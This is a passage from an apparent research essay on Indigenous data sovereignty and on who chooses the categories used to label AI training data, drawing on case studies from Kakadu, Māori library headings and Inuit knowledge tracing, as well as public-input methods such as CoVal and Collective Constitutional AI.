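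Te Mana Raraunga's principle 2.2 is the only one of the five clauses to mention categories. Its title is "Data disaggregation", which means breaking statistics down by group, so it probably refers to categories of people, such as tribes, more than categories of birds or illnesses. Categories that "prioritise Māori needs" also don't have to be Māori categories. For example, a statistician could arguably comply by publishing the usual employment figures separately for each tribe.

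The Model is less ambiguous. Data classification is one of its eight pillars, and it warns agencies not to assume that a single self-evident logic underlies every ontology, not to leave the ontology to outsiders who don't understand the Māori world, and not to treat the boundaries between categories as sharp. It also proposes *whakapapa*, or genealogy, as a framework for describing where data come from and how they are related. It doesn't supply a classification, but it calls for one "with urgency", led by Māori, and says that creating it would be a large project in itself.

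The UN's experts have since moved in the same direction. Their 2025 study includes data classification in its definition of data governance, which comes from a presentation by Tahu Kukutai, the Model's lead author. The experts also criticize existing systems for imposing "external categories and classifications" that conflict with how Indigenous peoples see themselves.

The right to decide categories does appear in these texts, but the clearest statements of it are in guidance and principles that developers can ignore. The Declaration, which has the most authority, barely addresses it. The principles also don't specify how a people would exercise the right. A people might write the label space itself, approve one that the developer has written, or add its own categories alongside the developer's. These options give a people very different amounts of power, and a developer could claim to respect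 CARE while offering only the last.

### Labels, a licence and a standard

Several practical tools are designed to attach a people's rules to the data. Traditional Knowledge Labels come from Local Contexts, an initiative that began in the United States and now also works in New Zealand. The labels apply to photographs, recordings and other heritage that a museum or library holds outside the community. The community chooses a label and can adapt its text to state, for example, that a ceremony is sacred, that only women should see an object, or that people tell a story only at a certain time of year. If a museum or researcher knows of an Indigenous interest in a collection, they can attach a notice.

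These labels are mainly for stating how to treat an item, whereas an annotator's labels classify what it shows. The two kinds overlap, because "a story for winter" is also a category, and a library catalogue may have no other place to record it. The community can therefore use a label to add its own category without waiting for the library to reorganise, while the library's headings stay the same.

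Te Hiku Media, a Māori media charity that promotes the Māori language, developed the Kaitiakitanga licence to protect the language data collected through its app. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku is meant to look after the data for the people it came from and decide who may use it and for what. Te Hiku has also developed its own AI tools for the language, and other Indigenous radio stations can upload recordings to one of them.

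A licence may be the strongest tool for protecting categories because it can contain conditions. A people could require anyone who uses its recordings to keep its classification and not publish a simplified version. A court might then enforce what would otherwise be only a principle, at least against someone who had accepted the licence.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes many of the standards that computers rely on, took up a project to define a standard way to describe and record the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, which covers where the data came from, who collected them and why. The project is for a "recommended practice", the IEEE's term for a document that mostly sets out what people should do, rather than what they must do. A common format would let software read this information automatically. It could record that a village in Bahia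 supplied a list of fish names, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in matching those names to species.

### After a model has trained on the data

Suppose a museum's website shows a photograph of a ceremonial object with a label restricting its use. A program that collects training data copies the photograph and caption but not the label, which is in a separate field. A developer trains a model on this photograph and billions of other captioned images. Training adjusts the model's numbers slightly for each batch of images, and the finished model contains no record of which adjustments came from the photograph. If the museum later takes the page down, the model doesn't change.

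A Traditional Knowledge Label can't prevent any of this. It informs people who read it and want to comply, and it puts others on notice, which may embarrass them later. The provenance standard would help a careful developer filter data before training, and it could help a community show where something came from. Both depend on the information surviving every copy, and taking a screenshot removes it.

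To enforce a licence, Te Hiku would first have to find out that a company had used its recordings, which is difficult when companies don't publish their training data. It would then need a court to agree that training required permission, and the company might be in another country. If the company had obtained the recordings from a third party, it might never have accepted the licence. Winning could bring compensation, but the company would have to retrain the model without the recordings to reliably remove their influence.

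Categories are harder still to protect, because copyright generally covers how someone expresses an idea, not the idea or fact itself. A company could lawfully listen to an interview about *carregado* fish, write down which fish belong to the category, and add the list to its own database. Article 31 of the Declaration includes intellectual property rights over traditional knowledge, but ordinary copyright law mostly doesn't recognise them. A World Intellectual Property Organization treaty adopted in 2024 requires patent applicants to disclose when an invention is based on genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge, but it doesn't apply to a company that trains a model without applying for a patent.

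Privacy law has a similar gap. Refusing to comply with an order under New Zealand's Privacy Act can lead to a fine of up to NZ$10,000, but the Act protects information about identifiable individuals, not a way of classifying rivers.

The most reliable protection is therefore possession, the "P" in OCAP. A developer can't scrape recordings that exist only on a server in the community. Possession can protect new data but does little about the century or more of reports, dictionaries and field notes that outsiders have already published, usually in the outsiders' categories.

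### The position in 2026

Indigenous technologists have put much of their effort into keeping possession of their communities' data. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a July gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. Graduates of its training programme for Indigenous people presented systems designed to run inside a community, with no data leaving the network, including a dental care app that stores health data locally and a teaching platform trained on cultural knowledge. Krystal Tsosie, a Diné geneticist, told the gathering that data determine "what the system sees". She wants communities to keep samples and data on their ancestral lands and to set the research questions. Setting the questions also gives a community a good deal of influence over the categories.

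Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, ran a workshop in New Zealand in November that compared today's data collection with the surveying and taking of Māori land. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Craig treats information as a living treasure that people look after but don't own. She and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it at the marae. Her main concern is that companies will take Māori knowledge and sell it back to Māori. Getting the categories right wouldn't satisfy her, because a company could reproduce every category faithfully and still do this.

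UN bodies have mostly continued to discuss the subject. The Expert Mechanism scheduled a panel on AI for its July session in Geneva. The notice for a related event, Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *Defending Territories, Protecting Defenders* (2026), repeated the previous year's finding that Indigenous peoples have limited control over their data. In September the UN's magazine published *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, an opinion piece in which Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park (2026), two researchers at the United Nations University, argue for "meaningful authority" over how developers build and use AI systems that draw on Indigenous data, languages and knowledge. The piece doesn't commit the UN to anything.

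National policy is more concrete but mostly concerns governments' own data. Canada's 2023–2026 data strategy for its federal public service makes Indigenous data sovereignty a priority, and Statistics Canada consulted Indigenous data users about the 2026 census. New Zealand's government refers agencies that share Māori data to the Model's pages on classification, but the trust that published the Model told the Expert Mechanism that agencies had put little of it into practice. None of these policies requires a private company to change an AI model's label space.

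### Does this conflict with open data?

Scientists have good reasons to share data, and letting each people restrict or reclassify its own data could make research slower and harder to check. For categories, the difficult part of FAIR is interoperability. Different computers must be able to combine the data, which usually requires a shared vocabulary, but CARE lets each people determine how data represent its knowledge.

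CARE's drafters reply that the two sets of principles are complementary and that developers should apply CARE first. Te Mana Raraunga likewise leaves Māori to decide which data are open and which are restricted. A database can record local categories beside the shared ones, so the conflict over categories is often smaller than it looks.

A real conflict remains, and someone has to lose, when a people wants to keep a category private or objects to outsiders publishing their own classification of something sacred. The whalers in Alaska gained a larger quota by sharing what they knew about bowheads, but they could reasonably have shared the migration route and withheld the names of their best hunting places. Open-data rules without exceptions would discourage people from sharing either kind of knowledge.

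### Who speaks for a people?

Under Article 18 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples take part in decisions through representatives whom they choose by their own procedures. A developer therefore can't obtain consent by picking a friendly elder or hiring one annotator. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024) argue in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* that Indigenous peoples are "rights-holders, not stakeholders", and that their rights take precedence over commercial interests.

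If members of a people disagree about categories, that is a reason to have a procedure for choosing them. Critics can raise the disagreement as an objection, but Canadians disagree too, and Canada doesn't have to wait for them to agree before it chooses the categories for a census.

A procedure for choosing categories can't make them an accurate description of how people think. If an elected council in a village like Siribinha adopted an official list of kinds of fish, a developer might be obliged to use it, yet most fishers might sort fish differently. Researchers would need something like a consensus test to find that out. Te Mana Raraunga accepts that collective rights will sometimes prevail over an individual's, but doesn't specify when. Someone with Māori and Samoan grandparents may also belong to two peoples whose authorities want different things.

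### Peoples across borders and peoples without recognition

The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Article 36 of the Declaration protects the right of peoples divided by borders to cooperate across them, and in 2024 the Saami Council adopted principles of Sámi ownership and data access based on CARE. These principles have to work under several legal systems. Norway doesn't break down its official statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, so there is no general basis for statistics about Sámi people there. A single Sámi authority would not necessarily mean a single set of categories, because there are several Sámi languages. The three words for an uncle come from one of them, Northern Sami.

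Other peoples have no authority that their state recognises. According to the Expert Mechanism, some states deny that Indigenous peoples exist on their territory. Cameroon published no results by ethnic group from its last census, in 2005, and many Indigenous births there go unregistered because they happen in the forest. Development Gateway's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) describes data sovereignty as suitable where communities "have been clearly identified", which leaves out many of those with the least power. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance suggests that communities without their own data rules use the CARE principles as a starting point. A community can show these principles to a developer, but it still needs someone to present them whom the developer accepts as its representative.

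Fishing villages that aren't Indigenous are in an even weaker position. The Declaration doesn't cover them, and OCAP is only for First Nations. Some researchers have proposed extending CARE to other groups, such as Roma people in genetic research. This would help communities whose categories are just as easy to overwrite, but it may also blur the distinction that Carroll and colleagues insist on. A fishing village has a good moral claim to be heard about its fish, whereas an Indigenous people claims the authority to govern. A developer who merely consults both groups fails to recognize the authority that the Indigenous people claims.

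### Does authority over categories include authority over facts?

Some of the clauses could worry a scientist. Under CARE, ethical data don't "stigmatize or portray" Indigenous peoples "in terms of deficit", and Te Mana Raraunga asks researchers to avoid analysis that stigmatises or blames Māori. A broad reading of these clauses could rule out publishing an accurate but unwelcome finding, such as a high rate of diabetes. The definition of Māori data also includes data about Māori environments, so it could cover a biologist's photograph of a New Zealand bird. It is unclear from the principles whether Māori authority would then extend to the biologist's own name for the bird.

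The broad reading fits badly with the rest of the texts. The same organisations demand more data on health, housing and income for each people, because they need the figures to govern and to press governments for services, so they are unlikely to want inaccurate ones. A more plausible reading is that researchers may report a high rate of diabetes but shouldn't present it as a defect of the people, especially if they never asked about the price of food or the distance to a clinic. An exception for accurate findings would make the wording safer, since leaders who wanted to hide something could use the current clause to do so.

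In other cases the choice of category does change a number. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a district have ancestors from a certain people, and 600 of them are enrolled members. A clinic finds diabetes in 120 of the 1,000, including 90 of the enrolled members. The rate is 12% if ancestry defines the group and 15% if enrolment does. Article 33 gives that people the right to decide who its members are, so it can insist on 15% as the rate for its members. It can't change how many of them have diabetes, and a doctor planning treatment for the whole district will still need to know about the 30 cases among those who aren't enrolled.

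## What happened when communities helped to make the categories?

Few AI projects have given a people the chance to exercise a right to decide its own categories, but librarians have argued since at least the 1970s over who should decide them. A library's subject headings work much like the set of labels for AI training data, and a reader who looks under a different heading from the cataloguer's may never find the book.

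### A request to the Library of Congress

In 1971 Thomas Yen-Ran Yeh, a librarian at Central Washington State College, wrote to the Library of Congress, whose classification many other libraries use. The classification placed "Indians of North America" in the era before Columbus. Yeh asked the Library to move the category into modern US history and add headings for the twentieth century, pointing out that American Indians had gained full citizenship in 1924.

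As Duarte and Belarde-Lewis recount in *Imagining* (2015), the cataloguer who replied, Eugene Frosio, turned him down. Frosio objected that the class would no longer signify "historical remnants", that published books have to justify a class, and that the change would be inefficient.

The objection about remnants only restates what Yeh complained about. The other two objections have some merit, because an empty heading helps nobody and other libraries would have had to recatalogue their books. But if classes are based on published books, the people who have published most will decide which classes exist.

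Duarte and Belarde-Lewis fault Yeh's proposal too, because he presumed that several hundred self-governing peoples would eventually assimilate and become one minority among Americans. The exchange was between two librarians, so if Yeh had won, Native readers would still have got an outsider's categories, though probably better ones.

### Brian Deer starts again

Three years later the National Indian Brotherhood, now the Assembly of First Nations, hired the librarian Brian Deer to catalogue its research collection. Deer, who was from Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community near Montréal, wrote a new classification scheme instead of petitioning anyone.

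Under the Library of Congress scheme, books on Indigenous medicine, education or psychology tended to be shelved in the history section with everything else about Indians. Deer built his classes around the subjects that First Nations organisations worked on, such as fishing, medicine and tribal law. He wrote them in English, so he changed how books were grouped much more than he changed the vocabulary. He then wrote a different scheme for each organisation that hired him.

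His work has lasted half a century. According to UBC Library, two librarians revised it for the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs between 1978 and 1980. One of them, Gene Joseph, later adapted it for a teacher-training collection that grew into the X̱wi7x̱wa Library at the University of British Columbia. The library still uses its own version. X̱wi7x̱wa Library's *Indigenous Knowledge Organization* lists four public versions that other libraries can modify. Chang, Seddon and Wethered (2025) describe how two school librarians in New Westminster began hearing about the system in 2022 and went to see it.

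But Deer's scheme has lasted by splitting into versions. UBC Library notes that it has no common standard, that collections apply it inconsistently, and that few libraries use it. The Union's own library had some books under an older version of the scheme and others under the Library of Congress's, a state that Ways of Knowing's *UBCIC Brian Deer Revision* calls "classification limbo". A new revision, on which Deer advised, resolved this. A Cree cultural institute in Quebec needed classes for the province's other Aboriginal and Inuit peoples as well as for the Cree. Deer had never meant his scheme to be universal, and a scheme that fits one community closely will usually need adapting before another can use it.

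### A second set of headings in New Zealand

New Zealand's libraries took a less drastic course and added Māori subject headings beside the existing ones. At the launch, the minister responsible for the National Library said that readers looking for material on the haka had previously had to search for "Maori postural dance" (her speech is in Scoop's *NZ Libraries Collaborate To Enhance Access To Information For Maori*).

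The work was slow. Te Rōpū Whakahau (2015), an association of Māori library workers, dates the first working party to 1998. In 2004 a researcher held group interviews with students, staff and library users in six places. A volunteer team with two advisers on Māori language and custom then drew up an initial set of headings, which the project launched in September 2005. In Open Shelf's *He reo e kōrerotia ana, he reo ka ora* (2018), a member of the working group recalls that the group's challenge was to produce the first 500 terms. The list later passed 1,400 terms.

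Some of the headings are more than translations. Duarte and Belarde-Lewis describe instructions that pair the Western heading "myths and legends" with the Māori concepts of history and genealogy. A book of stories about ancestors can therefore appear under both, so a reader who regards those stories as history no longer has to look for them under "myths and legends". The National Library of New Zealand's *How Ngā Upoko Tukutuku works* explains that each preferred term has a definition in Māori and English, with its broader and narrower terms, and that, where possible, dialect words carry the name of the tribe they come from. The library still assigns the usual Library of Congress headings as well.

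The headings have also been updated to reflect events. Vernau (2022) shows new ones for vaccines, lockdowns and quarantine, and the *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku Māori Metadata new and changed terms update* (2024) reports that another batch came out in January 2024 after some technical delays. This work needs funding, and the National Library of New Zealand's *Te Whakakaokao* describes a governance group drawn from three library organisations, a working group of about six to eight people who make the terms, and a researcher whom the group hires when it has the money.

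Te Rōpū Whakahau thinks the headings are still used too narrowly, even though Māori helped to make them. The National Library describes them as terms for material by, for and about Māori. The association wants cataloguers to apply them to everything, because a young person who grew up speaking Māori may want to search in that language for a book on any subject.

Duarte and Belarde-Lewis doubt that one list would work for Native North America. The Treaty of Waitangi gives New Zealand a political basis for two parallel sets of headings, whereas the United States has more than 600 tribes. A single "Native" list would repeat the Library of Congress's mistake on a smaller scale. They prefer projects such as the thesaurus that Cheryl Metoyer developed with the Mashantucket Pequot Nation for its museum. That thesaurus starts from the physical, the mental, the spiritual and the social.

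### Counting geese in Kakadu

One of the clearer cases of an Indigenous people deciding what an AI system should look for comes from Kakadu National Park in northern Australia. Robinson, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bininj/Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country in Kakadu*, describe a project overseen by a steering committee of elders from all the park's clans. (Bininj and Mungguy are names for the Aboriginal people of the area, and "Country" is the land they belong to and look after.) According to CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks*, the team spent 18 months before the AI work began finding out what the Traditional Owners wanted researchers to study.

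The committee settled on five indicators of healthy Country:

- the health and abundance of bush foods
- people's access and connection to Country
- training and jobs in looking after it
- the sharing of knowledge between elders and young people
- the sharing of knowledge with scientists

An ecologist working alone might well have ended the list at bush foods. Robinson and colleagues complain that even monitoring schemes designed around Indigenous knowledge often cover only the ecosystem. By this list, a floodplain full of geese is still unhealthy if no young people visit it.

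The AI measures only part of the first indicator. At a floodplain called Nardab, a model uses thousands of drone photographs to estimate the number of magpie geese and the spread of para grass, a weed that farmers introduced as cattle feed and that crowds out the birds' habitat. *Keeping Country healthy in Kakadu National Park* (NESP Northern Australia Environmental Resources Hub, 2020) reports that Bininj and Mungguy had also chosen to monitor turtles. The model did not measure them, perhaps because turtles are hard to see from the air. People assessed the rest by visiting the sites, scoring each indicator from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (healthy) and discussing the scores as a group. A dashboard shows the scores beside the model's estimates.

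The elders therefore influenced the choice of what to count. Nearly everybody agrees on what a magpie goose is, because it is a large, distinctive bird, so a harder test would be to ask a model to identify something that Bininj and biologists classify differently. The Traditional Owners also had a say in where the drones went. They worried that a drone might film sacred sites, including some that only men or only women may see, and they agreed rules with the researchers that let Indigenous authorities decide when to use the technology.

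The Canberra Times' *Microsoft teams up with Kakadu's owners* reported that the number of geese rose from 50 to 1,800 in a year. The increase suggests that clearing weeds worked, but it is very weak evidence about the categories, because spraying the grass would have helped the geese no matter who had decided to count them. The committee's own reviews are better evidence. Its members and the local co-researchers scored the research team's conduct after each round of work, and the team changed its methods in response. Work at a third site stalled after a fire in 2019 made it too dangerous to visit.

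### Rewriting a list of bad journalism

In the Kakadu project the community chose the subject. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which researchers instead arrived with a draft list of labels and asked people to criticise it. The subject was news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The researchers wondered whether software could help journalists cover it responsibly, for example by flagging an article that blames the victim. From December 2024 to October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part.

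The researchers had drawn up a list of good practices, such as giving a helpline number, and bad ones, such as sensational language, from published guidelines and one team member's earlier work. Fifty people attended the first workshop, which was held online in three languages. Participants proposed a category for grammar that hides the killer, as in "a woman was found dead", which they said was common in Spanish-language news. Their discussions also led the researchers to include photographs in the task, because a picture can suggest that the victim was to blame as effectively as a headline can. Each small group began with an example article that the organisers had already annotated, and participants in one group pointed out "six other things that weren't pre-annotated".

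After the same workshop, the researchers dropped their plan for a single list. Participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact place of a killing, since countries document crimes differently. Translation also caused problems, as when "passionate outburst", an English example of sensational language, became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse murder. The researchers held separate workshops in Spanish and English, each with its own version of the list, rather than take a vote or make the decision themselves.

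The Spanish workshop worked better than the English one. Most of its 31 participants came from Latin America, and the organisers grouped them by country or region. One group said that in the Caribbean, mentioning machete blows in a report also implies the social class of the people involved, so the researchers broadened the category for coverage that makes people seem alien. The 14 people in the English workshop came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They raised categories such as "honour killing" and "dowry death" but found it hard to agree on a list, which suggests that a shared language is a poor guide to whether people share categories.

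Gao and colleagues call the Spanish group's result a "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular purpose. The term is accurate, but it doesn't specify who decides that the agreement is good enough. In this case, the researchers mostly decided, as they analysed the recordings and revised the lists between meetings. They also set the pay without consulting participants, because they thought it unfair to burden people with a question they had little real influence over.

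This approach took months. Gao and colleagues estimate that a small team could have finished in a week by writing the labels and sending the articles to an online platform. Participants received $60 for the second round, or $100 if they led a group, and some payments arrived late because the universities were not set up to pay people in so many countries. Twenty-eight people went on to annotate an average of 15.5 articles each. That makes about 430 article annotations, a tiny number by the standards of AI training data. The team was still considering whether it could manage a second Portuguese workshop.

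In a feedback survey, participants gave an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned something relevant to their work. The survey didn't measure whether the revised labels describe the news better than the first draft did. The added categories are some evidence that they do, since people who had monitored these killings for years noticed things missing from the guidelines. But the participants shared feminist commitments, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so a group with deeper disagreements might not have reached even a tactical consensus.

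### Nine Inuit domains and 41 other labels

*IKTRACE*, by Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), is more ambitious because it needed categories for Indigenous knowledge as a whole. The system searches research papers for passages about Indigenous knowledge. Communities could then check how outsiders have described them, and future AI tools could draw on the passages the communities approve. The researchers, from Carleton University in Ottawa, had worked for more than ten years with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, an Inuit organisation in Cambridge Bay in the Canadian Arctic.

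The Inuit partners wanted to preserve Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect, and to have its words properly credited, for example by naming an elder who coins a new term. They also wanted control over how other people position them in writing. In January 2024 they met the researchers at a four-day workshop in Cambridge Bay about muskoxen and genetics. Muskoxen were a concrete topic for both groups because the animals matter for food, income, culture and wildlife management. The two groups then worked on the categories by video call and telephone from March 2024 to December 2025.

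They ended up with nine domains:

| Domain | Examples of its terms |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge holders and communities | elders, Inuit Circumpolar Council |
| Governance and sovereignty | Inuit laws, self-governance |
| Indigenous knowledge systems | spirituality, Inuktitut |
| Land, environment and resources | harvesting, wildlife management |
| Food systems and sovereignty | country food, safe butchering practices |
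| Health and well-being | traditional medicines, contaminants |
| Cultural materials and practices | kayak, drumming, feasts |
| Research and collaboration | co-management, meaningful engagement |
| Socio-cultural concepts | respect, seasonality, climate change, continual planning and preparation |

Most of the headings could come from a government report, but the terms are more distinctive. An environmental scientist would probably file climate change under the environment, but here it is in the ninth domain, along with respect and continual planning. That may reflect an Inuit view of what climate change is, or only that the domain also covers "contemporary challenges". Azin and colleagues say that the Inuit partners defined terms in their own frame of reference, but they don't describe which domains the partners proposed or what changed between drafts, so it is hard to tell which explanation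 is right.

The researchers then applied the system to 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, from 1990 to 2023. The software needed more specific instructions than nine broad domains, and the researchers wrote three further lists:

- Twenty labels for a program that picks out names and other entities, such as communities, organisations and regions. It found more than 100,000.
- Eleven categories for a program that compares the meaning of each sentence with a set of sample terms. It found more than 6,500 matches.
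- Ten fields for a service that uses a language model to fill in a form about each page. It produced more than 64,000 entries.

Azin and colleagues say the categories and fields align with the nine domains. Some of the eleven categories reflect a request from the Inuit partners, since they distinguish passages that treat a community as an active contributor from those that treat it as a passive subject. The ten fields match the domains less closely. Two of them, "conservation location" and "conservation strategy", cover a subject outside the nine domains, while food, health and material culture have no field of their own. A passage on safe butchering would have to go under "traditional knowledge" or be lost at that step, even though many of the documents come from a programme on contaminants in traditional food.

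One expert who works closely with Indigenous partners reviewed 20% of the entities and accepted 94.87% of them. This figure estimates precision, the share of the entities the program found that were correct. It doesn't measure recall, the share of the correct entities in the documents that the program found. Suppose the program found 100,000 entities, of which 95,000 were correct. If the documents contained 300,000 correct entities, the program would have found less than a third of them, but the reviewer would still accept about 95% of the entities it found.

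Someone could estimate recall by marking up a few documents by hand and counting what the program missed, but if they used the same 20 labels, they would also miss anything those labels don't cover. Participants in the news workshops could find six missing items in an example because they were free to read the whole article and object. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the program's suggestions can't point out what is missing, and ImageNet's makers found that people tend to accept suggested labels.

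The results were weaker where the categories required more judgment. Two professors and a doctoral student reviewed 105 of the sentence matches and found 68 (65%) in the right category. They thought 82 would be useful to communities, including at least 14 that were in the wrong category. Azin and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the language model's entries, but they found that it had invented some relationships and attributed others to the wrong source. Recognising "Nunavut Research Institute" as an organisation is easier than judging whether a paragraph treats Inuit as partners, but the second task is closer to what the Inuit partners had asked about.

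All of these reviewers were researchers with close ties to communities. Azin and colleagues plan a review by community members as the next stage. Until then, their claim of "strong community relevance" rests on what these researchers think a community would find relevant.

### Taking part and deciding

The five projects that went ahead gave communities different amounts of power at different points:

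| Project | Who proposed the first categories | Who could change them | What changed | How people judged success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brian Deer's scheme | Deer, for each organisation | each library | Indigenous subjects got their own classes | libraries kept using it |
| Māori headings | a project team, after group interviews | a group from three library bodies | a second set of headings beside the first | the sponsors counted and updated terms |
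| Kakadu | Traditional Owners, in workshops | the elders' committee | training, access and teaching counted as health | the committee and co-researchers scored the work |
| News workshops | researchers | participants proposed, researchers revised | new categories and separate lists | participants filled in a survey |
| IKTRACE | Inuit partners and researchers | both for the domains, researchers for the other lists | nine shared domains | researchers reviewed samples |

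No one in these projects built one version of a system with the developer's categories and another with the community's, then compared the results. The projects also differed in money, subject and the length of the relationships behind them, so a good outcome might be due more to ten years of trust than to the categories themselves. Long use is also weak evidence. Deer's scheme has lasted for fifty years, but so has the Library of Congress's, even though the Library refused to listen to communities.

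The cases show that people who know a subject will change a draft when they get the chance, and that some of their changes would not have occurred to the researchers. They also suggest that a community's influence tends to stop at the broad categories, which are easy for elders or workshop participants to discuss in a meeting. An engineer then makes dozens of smaller choices to turn those categories into something a program can use, and nobody brings these choices back to the meeting. In IKTRACE, the smaller choices determined what the software looked for.

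Participation can make matters worse. If a developer can truthfully say that a community helped to design the taxonomy, an outsider who objects to one of the labels seems to be arguing with the community. Critics call the general problem "participation-washing". Gao and colleagues use the term for token involvement without real sharing of power, and *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) applies it to projects that consult people briefly and then leave.

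Even a well-intentioned project that participants value can leave them out of its design. Sheppard and colleagues discuss StammerTalk, a collection of recordings of people who stutter. Researchers who stutter started it, and speakers later said that taking part had been empowering. Yet the core team had designed the project without the other speakers. In a survey like the one after the news workshops, speakers would have rated StammerTalk highly, but their ratings wouldn't have shown who designed it.

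More participation isn't always the remedy. Reading about murdered women is distressing, and more than a third of the 45 or so people at the second round of news workshops chose not to continue. Gao and colleagues conclude that people should be able to decide how involved to be. This is sensible, but those with the most time and stamina will then shape the categories most.

A community has more bargaining power when it can refuse to take part and keep its data. Azin and colleagues mention two refusals. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster with its own data licence, still held its recordings when it turned down companies that offered to buy them. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, had to demand that AI repositories delete material already taken from its dictionaries.

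## How can labels and values be collected without fixing the categories first?

People often improve a list of categories when they can correct it, as the news workshops showed, so it makes sense to ask them before anyone writes a list. Developers can let people answer in their own words and keep those words so that someone else can regroup them later. They still have to start with some category, since even the question "What fish do you know?" depends on the category "fish".

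### Surveys and preference ratings

The writer of a survey item fixes the categories at the start by choosing the question and the possible answers, so nobody has to merge or reword anything afterwards.

Preference ratings seem to demand less. A rater picks the better of two chatbot replies and doesn't have to accept anyone's definition of "respect" or "harm". Developers then train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a single score *r*. The usual formula is

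*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(r_B − r_A)]*

With this method, the developer chooses the prompts and usually has a model write the replies, and raters can't choose a category that no reply uses, as Haghighi and colleagues pointed out. The score also discards people's reasons. Suppose an old man makes a mistake, and 60% of raters prefer a blunt reply because they think respect means honesty, while 40% prefer a deferential one because they think respect means deference to age. The blunt reply will score 0.41 higher, as it would if every rater were unsure and leaned slightly towards bluntness. Further training favours whatever scores higher, so the chatbot may end up blunt nearly every time, even though 40% of raters preferred deference.

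The ratings are also hard to check. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out that the ratings usually come from a small set of paid workers, and that nobody can easily trace how one comparison affected the finished model.

### Asking raters for their reasons

One remedy is to ask raters to explain their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI built this way. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they also rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

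Other people's categories enter the process at several points. Participants saw the six ready-made criteria before writing their own, which probably influenced what they wrote. Language models then removed criteria they classified as unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective to apply, which could easily exclude a request to treat a river as a relative.

The scoring rule matters too. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw one another's additions, so only its author rated each new criterion. With the same average rating, a ready-made criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that a participant wrote. (The authors of new criteria may rate them more strongly than a group would, which would offset some of this.)

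OpenAI published this full set along with a shorter one. A language model, with human review, made the shorter set by rewording every criterion as something the answer should do, merging those that seemed redundant, and keeping up to four compatible ones per prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Someone had written that the answer should include the Islamic context, while another criterion was that it should contain no moral or religious commentary. None of the four surviving criteria mentions religion.

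Hitzig and colleagues tested both sets on new replies. The full set put 75% of pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, and the short set 76%, where chance would give 50%. They take this as a sign that the short set keeps most of the information. It does keep most of what predicts the average, but a concern that only a few people have barely changes an average, so this test couldn't show whether the short set had dropped it. Because the full set is public, other researchers can look for what the short one left out.

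### Public input to a constitution

A model's constitution is a written list of principles that a language model uses during training, in place of a human rater, to judge which of two replies is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way for the public to supply these principles. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software identifies statements supported by groups that otherwise vote differently. The researchers turned the results into principles and trained a model on them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution.

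Participants wrote the statements, so the words were their own at that stage. But Klingefjord and colleagues object that statements with broad support tend to be vague. One such statement was that the AI should always do the right thing. People who disagree about what is right can all vote for this, so their agreement on the sentence doesn't show that they share a category. One principle in the finished constitution called for the response with "the most good qualities", so which qualities counted as good depended on the model.

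OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise that started from examples instead of principles. OpenAI compared its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of the same roughly 1,000 participants whose criteria went into the CoVal dataset. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Participants ranked replies to prompts that OpenAI had chosen to match parts of the document, which they never read. A language model ranked the same replies by applying the document. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

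OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the responses and drafted new rules, while a language model proposed rules and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automatic method missed. However, a researcher can't read millions of responses. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists custom political content and erotica among the rejected proposals, which OpenAI considered too risky.

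OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether the new rules express what people meant by their rankings. Checking would have been fairly easy, since the company already knew how to reach them. The 80% figure is similarly limited, since it shows only that people mostly agreed with the document on questions OpenAI had drawn from it. They had no chance to raise a subject that the document leaves out.

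*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that AI companies have explored public input without meaningfully adopting it. That is a little too strong, since OpenAI did agree to change its document, though the company decided which changes to make. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal from November, would have the public repeatedly draft, test, criticise and refine the constitution of a "sovereign" model, one that a country builds for itself. This would let people correct a bad paraphrase. But a national constitution could still override the categories of an Indigenous people within the country, so the proposal moves the decision from a company to a state without settling who should make it.

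### Interviews and the moral graph

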